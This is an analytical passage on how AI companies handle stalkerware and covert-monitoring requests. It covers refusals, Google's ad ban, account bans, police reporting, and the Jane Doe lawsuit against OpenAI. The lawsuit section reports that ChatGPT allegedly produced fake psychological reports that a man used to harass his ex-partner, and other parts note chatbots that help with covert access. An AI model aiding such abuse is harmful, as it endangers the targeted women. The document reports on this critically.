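The objection is strongest against the aim of withholding coaching. If the man turns to a search engine after a refusal, he will find only general guides that don't take account of his household. But another chatbot can fit its advice to his situation as closely as the first could have, so whether one company achieves this aim depends heavily on what its competitors do.

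It's harder to say how the availability of help elsewhere affects the aim of not making monitoring seem normal. One company's refusal can't make excuses for monitoring hard to find while other systems write them freely. Still, a man who reads in a refusal that looking in secret is wrong might take it seriously, even if other chatbots tell him otherwise. Or he might dismiss it because three chatbots went along with him and only one didn't.

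The availability of the same help elsewhere does little to weaken the case for steering a user toward an alternative, provided he reads the offer before he leaves. Few people may accept, as few did in the Pornhub trial, but adding a sentence takes almost no effort, so even a low acceptance rate could make it worthwhile.

### What happened when companies restricted stalkerware

Google has tried to restrict the supply of stalkerware through its advertising rules. In 2017, searches for ways to catch a cheating spouse brought up thousands of ads for such apps, according to Inter Press Service. Google's *Update to Enabling Dishonest Behavior policy (August 2020)* banned ads for products "marketed or targeted with the express purpose" of monitoring someone without authorisation. Google began enforcing the ban worldwide on 11 August 2020.

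Google's ban still allowed ads for private investigators, an exception that Gizmodo's *Google Takes Aim at Stalkerware and Misses* criticised. It also allowed ads for technology that helps parents monitor underage children, according to TechRadar's *Ads for spying apps are evading Google filters*. The seller of a dual-use app could therefore keep advertising by describing its customers as parents.

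Google also enforced the ban inconsistently. TechCrunch found five app makers still advertising stalkerware after the ban, and Google then removed the ads, according to TechRadar's *Google pulls ads for stalkerware apps from Play Store*. In 2022, MIT Technology Review found companies whose websites addressed parents but whose ads appeared beside searches about spying on a partner. Google took some down and left many up, as XDA Developers' *Google has failed to execute its ban on stalkerware ads* reports. Malwarebytes' *Google is failing to enforce its own ban on ads for stalkerware* (2022) covers the same failure. The rule already covered how sellers target their ads, so Google could have removed these without rewriting it, by checking which searches the sellers were paying for.

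These reports show that some ads got past the ban, but not how much it reduced advertising, because nobody counted the ads the same way before and after. A ban on ads also doesn't affect ordinary search results, where Almansoori and colleagues later found many pages promoting spyware.

Restrictions in one place can push sellers to another. When Google removed stalkerware from its app store, developers could still place ads that sent buyers elsewhere to download it, as CyberScoop noted when Google announced a ban on such ads. Together, the two bans closed more routes than either could alone. A regulator's order, like the US Federal Trade Commission's ban on SpyFone, can force a seller out of the business, but that seller's customers can buy from a competitor.

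The most encouraging sign is that EFF thinks the number of distinct stalkerware products has fallen. AV-Comparatives tested 20 products from different vendors in 2020 and 2021, but only 17 in 2025. EFF suggests attention from regulators and competition from cheap Bluetooth trackers as possible causes, but says it can't be certain.

A smaller number of products doesn't mean fewer people are using them, since the remaining 17 could have more customers than the earlier 20 did. The two suggested causes also have different implications for targets. If regulators drove out sellers and their customers lost interest, abuse fell. If the customers bought trackers instead, the abuse continued in a different form, because a tracker reveals a woman's location but not her messages. Some may have gone back to using her passcode, which German support workers encountered far more often than stalkerware. The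 product count would be the same in all of these cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need to ask the same questions about every kind of monitoring every year, and even then they would miss targets who never found out.

### Common standards across companies

Lyu and colleagues want AI companies to agree on a minimum standard for requests involving digital abuse. They also want companies to report refusal rates separately by relationship and type of abuse, because an assistant with a high average refusal rate can still frequently help someone access a wife's phone.

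The claim that the most permissive system sets the standard for everyone goes further than the evidence behind it, which comes from testing chatbots, not following users. The claim is true only if people who are refused reliably look for another system that will help and find one. If many don't, a shared standard could help without covering every model. Bringing one or two popular outliers into line would remove the easiest alternatives, though open-weight models would remain available to people willing to seek them out.

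A shared standard would also spread its mistakes to every assistant that adopted it. At present, a survivor whom one assistant wrongly refuses can try another, just as an abuser can after a justified refusal. Companies should therefore keep any common rule narrow. It could sensibly prohibit helping someone secretly read an adult's messages, but it should not prohibit discussing how stalkerware works.

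### Closing accounts

Companies can also act against the user. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for people planning violence or other harm. Automated systems flag activity, and trained staff read it in context, including earlier conversations. OpenAI can close the account and any others the user has, and try to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company can also issue warnings or limit access, and it accepts reports from outsiders.

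Anthropic has a similar range of responses and adds that a blocked reply doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules. That is the right approach to a single question about a girlfriend's phone, which could be a late-night impulse that the man drops by morning. A month of questions about getting into her accounts would be much better grounds for closing his Anthropic account.

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, but overturned bans were less than 0.4% of all bans. The share of mistaken bans could be well above 0.4%, because most people didn't appeal. It is probably below 11%, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The figures cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported regions,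 so they don't show how often Anthropic acts against stalkers.

Like a user who is refused, a banned user can go to another company. But he may lose his saved conversations and whatever the assistant had stored about the target.

### A stalking victim sues OpenAI

In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that it ignored signs that her ex-boyfriend was using ChatGPT to stalk her. The case is about harassment and threats rather than access to her phone, but it is relevant to covert access because it concerns what a company should do when someone reports that a user is targeting them.

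According to Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), the man had GPT-4o write dozens of reports on her, styled as psychological assessments. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. She says he sent such material to her family, friends and business contacts. On 28 August 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity it classed as "Mass Casualty Weapons" and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised. He then emailed OpenAI's safety team a link to one of the reports, with her full name in the title.

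Doe reported him to OpenAI on 13 November. She alleges that the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and never contacted her again. His messages became threats, and police arrested him in January 2026 on charges including communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but the state failed to move him to a mental health facility in time, and on 8 April the court ordered his release.

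These are allegations, and Doe had not seen his chats when she sued. Her lawyers relied on what he had sent her, including emails to OpenAI on which he had secretly copied her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with her report in November, unless "the situation" meant his release.

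In her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), a request for an emergency order, Doe asked that OpenAI go beyond a suspension by making sure he had no new accounts, telling her if he tried to use ChatGPT, warning other potential victims and the police, and handing over his chats. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the chats to her lawyers.

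Eugene Volokh, a law professor, criticised the procedure in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). The court restricted the man's access to a means of communication without hearing him, because he wasn't a party to the case. Volokh saw no such free-speech problem if OpenAI closed the account on its own initiative. Companies therefore have more freedom to act than courts, but a wrongly banned user may depend on the company's own appeals process.

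The case also shows how easily an outsider can misread a chat. Doe's lawyers cite a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as a sign of danger. Volokh suspects it concerned the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women harms the fetus, and the complaint itself lists a file of his on that subject. Another title, "Violence list expansion", is harder to explain innocently. The lawyers allege that a reviewer restored the account in August despite both conversations, but they know the titles from a screenshot the man sent in late September, so the conversations may not have existed at the time of the review.

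### Reports to the police

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It came under pressure in Canada after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, because it had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 without telling the police. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it would now report that account. It said it had made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Canada's justice minister had threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic, sees a gap in the rules on when companies must report.

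Whether companies have a legal duty to warn anyone is still disputed. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn.

Most requests to read a partner's messages would fall far short of OpenAI's threshold for involving the police, and that seems right. A man who asks how to search his girlfriend's phone may be planning a crime, but sending the police to him over one question would often be an overreaction. It would be different if he also threatened to kill her if she left him by Friday.

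Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since July 2026, gives the company more latitude. It allows disclosure to the authorities or other third parties when Anthropic believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm or address illegal activity, according to *Anthropic's new privacy policy*. This could cover covert access, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to report it.

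The police can also start from the target's complaint. OpenAI discloses user data to governments in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). If a woman reports her ex-partner, investigators can seek his chats, and OpenAI doesn't have to guess from the chats alone whether he is dangerous. This route doesn't help a woman who doesn't know her ex-partner is monitoring her.

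### False accusations and survivors' privacy

Suppose 100,000 people discuss monitoring a partner and 2,000 of them are planning to do it. A detector that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 1,800 planners and 4,900 other people, so nearly three-quarters of those flagged would be innocent. If human reviewers then cleared 90% of the innocent people and mistakenly cleared 10% of the planners, 1,620 planners and 490 innocent people would remain, so almost a quarter of those still flagged would be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever the behaviour is much rarer than talk about it.

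Many of the people wrongly flagged would be survivors, because they write about spyware, threats and violent partners. One might type "he says he'll kill me", or admit that she has thought about killing him. If the company closes her account, she loses her notes and perhaps her safety plan. If it calls the police, officers may arrive while her abuser is at home, and he will want to know why they came. Al-Sibai reported that many users were angry in 2025 when OpenAI said its staff might refer threatening conversations to the police. A survivor who hears about such monitoring might stop asking for help.

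An abuser can also use the complaints system to try to get his ex banned. Doe's ex-boyfriend allegedly had ChatGPT write reports that made her look like the abuser, and an abuser could send a similar report to a company with his complaint. OpenAI may take action against people who submit clearly unfounded complaints, but it first has to recognise that the complaints are unfounded.

Warning the target has risks too. The company may not know how to reach her safely, and if her partner reads her phone, he could see the warning. She might also be in no danger, in which case the company would have told her about an embarrassing question her boyfriend once asked.

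A company should demand more evidence for more drastic measures. It can refuse a request based on its wording alone, because a mistaken refusal does the user fairly little harm. It should close an account only if there is a clear pattern of misuse or a well-supported report, and only after human review, and the user should be able to appeal. It should report someone to the police on its own initiative only if there is a credible threat to somebody's safety. When a target reports a user, the company should compare the report with the user's conversations and reply to the target. OpenAI's policy is to tell people who report violations, "as appropriate", whether it took action, but a stalking victim may find this too vague to rely on.

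### How could researchers measure the effect?

The most direct way to test what refusals achieve would be to randomly answer some requests for covert access and refuse others, then compare what happened to the targets. No ethics board should approve this experiment, because the targets would bear the risk without having agreed to take part, and telling them could put some of them in danger.

A safer trial could refuse everyone but vary the reply. A company would randomly give people who clearly ask for covert access either a brief refusal or a refusal with an offer of help, then record how many rewrote the request, left, or accepted the offer. To learn whether they went elsewhere, researchers would need volunteers who had already agreed to share their browsing history. If 20% of people visited a stalkerware site within a day of a brief refusal, and the longer reply cut this to 15%, detecting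 the difference with the usual 80% chance would take about 900 people in each group, so the study would need a very large panel. People who know that researchers can see their browsing may also behave better than usual.

This trial would show which refusal works better, but not whether refusing works better than answering. A separate laboratory study could come closer to answering the second question. Researchers would put made-up messages on phones they own and ask volunteers to get to them, with some volunteers using only a search engine, some using an assistant that refuses, and some using one that helps. The times and success rates would give estimates of *s* and *a* without exposing anyone's real messages. But the study would teach some volunteers what the refusal is meant to keep from them, and screening can't reliably identify people who might misuse it. It also couldn't estimate *d*,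 because people paid to complete a task have little reason to give up when an assistant refuses.

Researchers could also wait for a company to change its policy for its own reasons and compare users before and after. If the company introduced the change in some countries first, the others could serve as a comparison. But company logs would record only what users did in the chat, not what they did to the target. The logs would also contain survivors' private conversations, which researchers should see only in aggregate. Somebody would have to decide beforehand what to do if a conversation revealed that a woman was in danger.
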